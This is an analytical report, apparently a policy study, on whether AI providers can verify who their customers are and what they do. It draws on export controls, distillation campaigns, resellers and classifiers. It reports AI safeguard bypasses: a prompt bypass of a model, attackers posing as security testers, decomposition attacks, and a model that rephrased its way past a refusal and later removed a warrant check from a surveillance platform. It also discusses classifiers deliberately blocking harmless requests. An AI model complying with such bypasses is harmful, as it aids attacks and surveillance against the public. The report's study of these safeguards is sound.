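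For teams without credentials, it may be better to supply the results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer a model towards harmful work. Anthropic's Claude Security lets customers on the Enterprise plan scan code they own with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit.

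This reduces the need for vetting but does not remove the risk. Many companies use the same open-source code, so a flaw that a customer finds in its own copy may also exist in everyone else's. A team that tests whether flaws can be exploited still needs more than a list of repairs.

Wybitul suggests letting researchers in countries without suitable certificates apply for manual approval while providers work with local authorities on a permanent solution. Reviewers could then consider evidence that does not fit a standard form, but this would take staff time. High demand has already pushed Anthropic's Red Team reviews beyond their two-week target.

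## Whether a provider can tell who its customer is

People who apply for trusted access want the provider to identify them, and they can wait days or weeks for an answer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to start separating Americans from foreigners immediately among all users of its two newest models, but Anthropic could not do it.

### The foreign-national order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received an export control directive suspending access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The suspension applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees but did not affect its older models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's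 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the directive as the first export control to target specific AI models.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

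The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The company described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

A passport check at sign-up would not have been enough either. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this could extend to foreign employees and contractors who reach a model indirectly. For example, a programmer at a Texas bank might use Fable 5 through the bank's coding software without ever opening an Anthropic account, and only the bank would know the programmer's nationality. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have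 needed every business customer to sort its own staff by nationality.

The order also matched the danger poorly. Amazon's researchers had found a flaw in a limit on use, and an American criminal, whose access the order as written left in place, could have typed the same prompts. The Commerce Department may have chosen nationality because its export powers cover foreigners' access to technology but not Americans'.

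The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* defended the government's concern. Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so if users could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose a serious enough risk to justify intervention. That is a reasonable argument for suspending the model, but it applies equally to users of every nationality. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that no provider can make a model impossible to trick. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

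On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms the next day, and customers of the large cloud companies regained it soon afterwards.

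The settlement relied on restricting use. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produces more false positives. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing, rapid notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Its announcement included no plan to check users' nationality, and foreign users in supported countries regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as Americans.

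### Location, residence, nationality and control

It can be hard to tell whether a customer is "foreign", partly because the word can refer to four different facts: where someone is when they use the model (location), where they live (residence), which state counts them as a citizen (nationality), and who can give orders to the organisation they work for (control). These usually coincide, so a provider might check one and assume the others. The table applies each test separately to three people for whom these facts differ.

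| Person | Location (OpenAI's country list) | Nationality (June order) | Control (Anthropic's ownership rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen living in Berlin, employed by a German-owned firm | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| US citizen on a work trip to Beijing, employed by a Texas-owned firm | Refused during the trip | Allowed | Allowed |
| German citizen living in Singapore, employed by a Beijing company's subsidiary | Allowed | Barred | Barred |

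Permanent residence complicates the nationality test. US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, but Anthropic's statement mentioned no such exception to the June order. A Canadian with a green card could not have known from the statement whether the order applied to them.

A provider can also confuse these facts when it enforces its own rule. The users who said they lost Claude accounts after showing Russian documents had given Anthropic evidence of their nationality, but its rule depends on location and ownership. A Russian passport makes it more likely that its holder lives in Russia, but a provider that treats it as proof of residence will also shut out Russians who have emigrated, including those who left because they opposed their government.

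### What each check can establish

No single check covers all four facts, and several establish less than they appear to.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | The country from which a connection reaches the provider | Users who connect through a machine in another country; residence and nationality |
| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued the card | Who uses the account, and where the cardholder lives now |
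| Phone number | That someone could receive a message on a number from a given country | Who that person is, and whether they still hold the number |
| Identity document | The holder's name and, on a passport, one nationality | Current location, employer and any second nationality |
| Company registry | That a company with this name, address and number exists | Who uses the account and, in many countries, who owns the company |
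| Ownership records | Who held the shares on a certain date | Later sales, hidden owners and control through contracts |

Network location and payment cards are easy to check and work well for identifying customers who make no effort to hide. They are also useful in combination with other details. If an account has a Japanese card, a Brazilian phone number and connections from four countries in a day, the provider has good reason to ask for more evidence, though a travelling consultant could produce the same pattern.

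Providing identity documents is more trouble for the customer. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a photo ID and selfie check run by an outside company, Persona. Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

The accepted documents include driver's licences as well as passports. A US driver's licence is good evidence of its holder's name but not of citizenship, because states also issue licences to noncitizens. So even if every user of Fable 5 had passed this check before 12 June, Anthropic could not have sorted all of them by nationality.

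Most of Anthropic's users have probably not passed its identity check. Anthropic uses the check for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. It has not said what percentage of users will encounter the check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

Organisations must register their company details and have a representative show photo ID, but the list of required information does not mention shareholders. Anthropic would therefore have to find out elsewhere whether a customer meets its ownership rule. A real company with an honest representative could pass the identity check and still be ineligible.

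All these checks also describe a single moment, so they cannot reveal a customer who later hands the account to someone else.

### 24,000 accounts

The most detailed evidence on proxies concerns rival developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges even though Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies.

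| Laboratory | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Matching patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

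Other companies that had seen the same people on their own platforms confirmed some of these links. In every case, Anthropic identified the customer from the accounts' behavior, after they had passed the sign-up checks. It described prompts that looked harmless on their own, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, but became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

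Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer could reach that number, so a per-account limit low enough to catch many of these accounts would also have caught many honest users. The laboratories bought access from commercial proxy services that spread the traffic over Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

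The exclusion did not delay access to new models by much. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders cannot check how it attributed the accounts. The figures include only the accounts Anthropic found, so if the attributions are right, evasion was at least this large. OpenAI, also a competitor, has provided some support. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

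Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Under a wider requirement, checking 24,000 accounts would cost $48,000 at Wybitul's estimate of $2 per identity check, or 0.3 cents for each exchange the laboratories obtained. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford this. It would have more difficulty finding thousands of people with genuine documents who would lend their names and faces, particularly if the provider refuses to let one person verify many accounts. Anthropic's tighter checks covered only some kinds of account, and four months later it accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a further campaign.

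### Police, propagandists and students

Companies also find excluded customers among individual users. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, but that restriction had failed to keep this user out, and the model's refusal stopped the request.

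In another case OpenAI banned a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a tool to monitor social media, which the user said was for a government client. OpenAI could read the requests but was still unsure which country they came from, saying only that the user was "possibly" connecting from China through a virtual private network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes a ban on a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin.

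Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia had used its Gemini model, with Iranian groups the heaviest users. Google did not offer Gemini in any of the four countries.

Some of these users identified themselves. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, people running one covert campaign asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports, which revealed the precautions the group was taking to avoid detection. A careful user would not make that mistake. Investigators usually start from suspicious activity, so someone in Shanghai who uses ChatGPT only to correct business letters may never appear in a threat report. The published cases therefore give little idea of how many people in excluded countries have access.

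Users also vary too much for one kind of check to work on all of them. The operations that Anthropic had disrupted by September 2026 included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and exploit development by a group of Chinese undergraduates, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). An ownership test can exclude a technology company's subsidiary, but not students who have no company.

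### The market in resold access

Most people who evade a customer-category exclusion can pay a reseller instead of creating fraudulent accounts themselves. The provider then sees only the reseller's account.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured this trade by examining the code that academics publish with their papers. Among papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that called a language model over the internet. Twenty-one of these, or 23%, used at least one "shadow API", an unofficial service that resells access without regional restrictions. They then searched other public code for traces of these services, and in total identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Most of these papers' authors worked in places such as China where some of the models were unavailable.

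Those users were mainly researchers writing papers, which supports the objection that an exclusion mostly affects harmless people. But the method was unlikely to find anyone else, because hackers and weapons laboratories do not post their code for reviewers. The 23% comes from a small sample of researchers, so it does not measure the share of all AI users who buy from resellers.

The resellers themselves were hard to identify. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. An AI provider therefore has to identify both an unknown reseller and that reseller's unknown customer.

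Newer studies suggest that the trade is growing, at least among amateurs. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 public software projects that turn free access to AI products into a service other programs can use. Of these projects, 93% were created in 2026, and almost half between August and October. They drew on 64 AI services, and 58 of the 62 whose terms were available explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

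These numbers count projects, not users, and half the projects had at most one "star", a mark of interest from other programmers. Many of the people involved were probably trying to avoid paying rather than to get around an exclusion. The most common source was DeepSeek's free website, which is open to users in China.

Resellers also supply attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC did not say how much of the increase came from open models and how much from resellers. If most of it came from open models,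 better identity checks at OpenAI or Anthropic would have prevented little of it.

### What an exclusion still achieves

An exclusion can still be useful when some customers evade it. Supporters can argue that it makes access more expensive, reduces excluded customers' use, gives the provider a simple reason to close accounts, and deters large companies. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

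Measured prices do not support the claim that evasion costs more. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, which are services that pass a customer's requests on to a model. Each offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten advertised prices below the official ones, and ten charged the same or more. Wu and colleagues did not choose the relays at random, and not every relay breaks a provider's rules. They bought access from the United States, through English-language sites that took credit cards or PayPal, so a buyer in Shanghai may face different prices.

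Buying through a relay often has drawbacks. Wu and colleagues compared each relay's answers to factual questions with the official model's. In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays behaved differently from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten more expensive ones. With so few relays, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than the official service did for identical requests. One of them demonstrably charged for the extra tokens.

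Zhang and colleagues found larger differences at three of their 17 services. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a test meant to identify which model had produced an answer. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers. One possible cause is that resellers sold a cheaper model under a false name. For a provider concerned about security, this is a partial success, because some excluded customers are using a weaker model than the one they think they bought. But the buyers with the most at stake can test several resellers and choose the one that performs best.

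The effect on volume is unmeasured. Anthropic counted the exchanges that got through, and its figures don't measure how many more there would have been if Chinese companies could have bought Claude openly. The effect also depends on what the customer wants. A bank that runs its customer service on a model needs it every day, so each closed account interrupts its business. A laboratory copying a model needs only enough answers to train on, and MiniMax had obtained more than 13 million before it released the model it was training.

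Excluding a category of customer gives a provider a legal advantage, though nobody has measured how much harm it prevents. An exclusion lets Anthropic close an account once it establishes that the user is in an unsupported country or works for an excluded company, even if every request was harmless. Otherwise, it would have to show that the account was breaking a use prohibition, for instance by copying Claude. An exclusion helps less against a proxy network that replaces each account as soon as it is closed, or against a reseller whose real name the provider doesn't know.

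Customer restrictions plausibly deter large companies, but the effect has not been measured. A listed company with auditors and foreign customers takes a legal risk when it breaks a supplier's terms, and a product that depends on a reseller could suddenly stop working. The revenue Anthropic expected to lose in 2025 suggests that some sizeable customers had been buying openly and would have to stop or hide their identity, but the forecast does not show how many did each. The reports about ByteDance and Ant Group, and Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba's affiliates, suggest that some large companies were not deterred.

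## Whether a provider can tell what its customer is doing

To enforce a use prohibition, a provider has to judge what each request is for, though it doesn't have to know who the customer is. At best it can see what the customer types and what the model answers. It can rarely see what the customer does with the answers, so it has to infer the purpose from the text and from patterns of use.

### From refusal to account closure

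A provider can enforce its rules on its own service in four stages: it can train the model to refuse, use classifiers that can block an exchange even when the model would have complied, search stored records, and act against the account.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests works mostly when the requests are blunt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian malware developer who made ten openly malicious requests, nine of which Claude refused. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. In another case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to China's security services. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

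Classifiers catch some of what training misses. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. At the model's launch in June, a flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier needs a threshold between harmless and harmful requests. Fable 5's classifiers block requests to build a chain of software exploits, which are clearly harmful, and requests to find weaknesses in a program, which could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

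Blocking some harmless requests as a safety margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow kind of behaviour. If that behaviour falls within the margin, the jailbreak is unlikely to lead to damage.

Anthropic classifies Amazon's bypass, which prompted the June 2026 order, as minor. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, although it comes from the company whose safeguard failed.

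The retrained classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to that technique. The classifier also produces more false positives, which interrupt routine coding and debugging. Nobody knows what share of all harmful requests the classifiers catch, because nobody can count the ones they miss. Before launch, outsiders searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

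An independent benchmark for AI agents, Agents' Last Exam, gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards diverted to it. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the gap.

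Biologists and chemists initially lost the most, because Anthropic sent most questions in their fields to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier so that it stops many fewer harmless requests while still covering dual-use research.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose customers send a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would raise 99 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be real.

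These inputs are illustrative. The 0.5% is close to the wrongful refusal rate that Wybitul cites for one existing set of classifiers, but the misuse rate is invented. The filter is the same throughout the table, and only the senders of the million requests change.

| Senders | Harmful requests | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified customers | 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
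| General public | 100 | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Accounts linked to a known proxy network | 10,000 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |

An alarm about a verified customer is therefore much weaker evidence of misuse than the same alarm about a suspicious account. False alarms outnumber real ones by even more if the verified customers are security testers, whose daily work resembles an attack. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of their requests, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms for every ten real ones. This is a good reason to loosen the filter for approved testers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, provided that the vetting makes misuse rarer.

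The number of false alarms a provider can accept depends on how it responds to each alarm. Sending a harmless question to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance. Closing an account because of a single alarm would be indefensible if only 2% of alarms were real. Staff would need about 425 hours to check all 5,099 alarms at five minutes each.

Records help the provider because misuse tends to cluster in particular accounts. If the provider investigated only accounts that set off at least three alarms in 20 requests, and the filter's errors were independent, it would investigate about one harmless account in 7,500 and almost certainly any account that sent 20 harmful requests. But the errors are not independent, since a virologist's work may set off the same false alarm repeatedly. An attacker can also stay below this threshold by sending one request from each of 20 accounts.

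### Attackers who said they were security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

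The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic detected the group from its pattern of requests after the individual requests had failed to expose it, but by then the attacks were under way. A large testing firm with 30 clients might also send thousands of such requests, and only the clients could confirm that they had hired it.

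A false purpose is very easy to invent, and Anthropic found more examples in 2026. A user in China who wanted help with an anti-torpedo system claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Researchers working on a virus described their modifications in terms of lost biological function, although the project's aim was to find changes that enhanced it.

In a decomposition attack, a customer splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, so it doesn't need to lie. An army forbidden to use the satellite tool for targeting could ask it to mark passable roads, count the vehicles beside a bridge and give the bridge's coordinates, all of which a relief planner might also request. A weapons group in Yemen divided its work in a similar way, so that no single session revealed its aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired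 a guided rocket, apparently without success.

Sometimes the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 users talked to these invented people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic concluded that the deception could not be detected from within any exchange.

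Even an honest statement of purpose can mislead a provider, because researchers may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic has concluded that it cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use biology. A classifier in this field cannot prevent harm without also blocking beneficial work, so the company now thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. This is a large concession from a company whose general policy focuses on uses, although it had already announced plans for a trusted access programme in June.

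The same report contains evidence against judging researchers by their institution alone. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

### Customers whose records the provider cannot read

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. Classifiers still work because they act while the model is responding, but the provider has no stored conversations to search for patterns. Anthropic has waived its retention requirement for eligible businesses that use Fable 5.2 in their own internal applications until its customer-held storage scheme is ready.

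OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that its existing checks on these customers assessed each interaction separately. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that automatically compares related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

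Unlike Anthropic's scheme, this could help catch a customer that is itself breaking the rules, because OpenAI receives a signal and can act on it. But if the signal is only "cyber misuse, severe", OpenAI has little to help it tell an attacker from an authorised tester. It would have to rely on customers to volunteer evidence, and a dishonest customer could volunteer something misleading.

People who want to hide their work already look for zero-retention services. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request involving a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, some of them associated with military institutions. The platform used a zero-retention service to conceal what its users were asking. Anthropic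 banned the accounts it had found, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

The classifier worked as intended in that case, but Anthropic needed a wider investigation to discover the platform behind the request. Even after finding the platform, Anthropic could not keep the users out.

### Resellers, stolen keys and finished software

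Resold access makes patterns of use hard to interpret. One relay Anthropic discovered had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who saw a question about viruses followed by one about payroll software could not assume that the same person had asked both.

Stolen API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to a model, can make an innocent company look guilty. One activist hacker spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended into the key owners' normal traffic. Closing the account stops the attack but also cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

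A provider that has neither live classifiers nor records on a classified network has to rely on the customer's reports and on refusals it trained into the model before delivery.

Closing an account does not undo completed work, even when the provider can see every request. A consultant used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part of the platform that wrote intelligence dossiers on phone numbers. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform ran on local machines with a local model, so the ban did not affect it.

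### Llama and the Chinese military

With open-weight models, the developer has to rely on the licence. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its acceptable use policy prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. This was a use prohibition, since the policy did not name any country's army.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Two of the three institutions behind the work belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Meta said any use of its models by the army was unauthorised and broke its policy. But Meta could not cut off the researchers' access by closing an account, because they already had the model's files.

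Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers had described it in an academic paper. A laboratory that kept its work secret would have been much harder to find. Outside reporting also alerted Microsoft to the Israeli military unit's use of its cloud, but Microsoft could at least switch off the services involved. The ChatBIT paper shows that the researchers built a tool with Llama, but not that the army put it into service or gained much from it. Meta dismissed the version of Llama they used as outdated.

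Within days Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies and contractors for national security work. It later extended this to some allied governments. The rule then depended on both the customer and the use, so an American defence contractor could be allowed an application that remained forbidden to a Chinese one.

Meta's policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, keeps the general ban on military and espionage uses. It also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals who live in the European Union and companies whose main place of business is there. This restriction does not apply to people who only use a product built on those models.

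The licence probably matters most to established companies, which have lawyers and something to lose in court. A foreign military laboratory has much less reason to worry about a lawsuit from Meta.

### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of appeals. It reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), more than 16 times the figure for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The table also includes the second half of 2024, from an earlier report (Anthropic, 2025).

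| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The rise in bans does not show that misuse grew 16-fold. Anthropic had more users in 2026, and it may have become better at detecting violations or quicker to ban. The 2026 report also refers to breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and regional policy, while the earlier reports mention only the usage policy. Millions of the bans could therefore have been unrelated to harmful requests.

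Serious cases are far fewer. To study how attackers use Claude, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026.

Appeals provide a rough check on mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about one in nine of the appealed bans, a much higher proportion than before. The 42,000 reversals amount to less than 0.4% of all bans, but only about 3% of banned users appealed, so the remaining bans were not necessarily correct. Someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may move to another service instead.

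None of these figures measures how many violations Anthropic missed. A provider that banned every suspicious account could publish the same totals as one that caught a tenth of its real offenders.

There is little independent evidence on enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The scores do not measure how well any company enforces its everyday usage policy.

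Outsiders can test some safeguards by sending a model forbidden requests and counting the refusals. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Such tests measure how a model responds to requests the testers invent. To estimate how many real customers break the rules unnoticed, an auditor would need a random sample of customer conversations, but zero-retention customers have arranged for the provider not to keep theirs.

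## How lists of users and uses have held up in export control

Export officials have restricted both customers and uses for much longer than AI companies have. The US government has published the Entity List since 1997, and since October 2022 it has used both kinds of restriction to keep advanced AI chips from China. Chinese companies looked for ways around each restriction.

### What a seller has to know

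An exporter needs a licence to send an organisation on the Entity List the items specified in its entry, which are often all those regulated by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can approve the sale, but it usually starts by presuming that it will refuse. BIS can add names quickly. In December 2024 it announced 140 additions at once, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

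The military rules identify buyers by description as well as by name. For China and a few other countries, an exporter of certain goods needs a licence if it knows the buyer is a military end user. The term covers armed forces, national police, intelligence agencies and any organisation whose work is meant to support military uses. BIS names some of these on a Military End-User List but warns that the list is incomplete. The exporter also needs a licence if it knows the goods are for a military end use, whoever buys them.

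Suppose an exporter sells servers of a restricted type to run the satellite tool in China. It needs a licence if the customer is the army, even if the army wants them for mapping floods. If a farm insurer buys them to find targets for an artillery unit, the use triggers the licence requirement, but only if the exporter knows about the artillery unit.

"Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer it when a seller ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS publishes warning signs, called red flags, such as a buyer with no business history or an order that does not fit the buyer's trade. It added eight more in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

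A single licence can combine limits on users and uses. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must rule out military, intelligence and weapons uses and check every party against the lists, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Chinese importer must vet its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

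The law firm Fenwick lists further conditions. The application must disclose intended remote users who are located in any of eight places, including China and Russia, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The recipient must not pass models trained on the chips to users unknown to BIS. Much of the vetting falls to a company that the Chinese government could order to help an intelligence agency.

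American officials can carry out end-use checks, visiting buyers to confirm that goods are where they should be. BIS reported about 1,500 of these checks worldwide in the 2023 financial year, when the United States exported roughly $2 trillion of goods, though most of those goods needed no licence. In early 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which many of the disputed chips passed. An official who visits can count the chips in a rack but cannot see what they are being used for, or for whom.

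### Listed companies and their subsidiaries

When BIS lists a company, its owners can register another one the next day. Until September 2025, a listing also did not automatically cover the company's legally separate subsidiaries, although exporters were supposed to treat the connection as a red flag.

BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule extended the Entity List, the Military End-User List and some sanctions listings to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. It counted indirect stakes and combined the stakes of multiple listed owners. It also covered 50-50 joint ventures, which the numerical threshold in Anthropic's similar test does not.

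The Affiliates Rule restricted a listed company's new subsidiary from its first day, provided the exporter could find out who owned it. A shell company registered in an employee's name would still have looked independent.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks, which is too short to show whether it would have worked. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) described the extension as part of the trade truce between the US and China. China in turn suspended its own export controls on 16 US organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

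AI chips had a separate ownership rule, which also developed a gap. According to BIS, exporters had needed licences since 2023 to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could buy chips without a licence.

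BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that they could not. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reported a claim that subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in the meantime. That number is uncertain, but the clause had been in doubt for a year, which was long enough to place large orders.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

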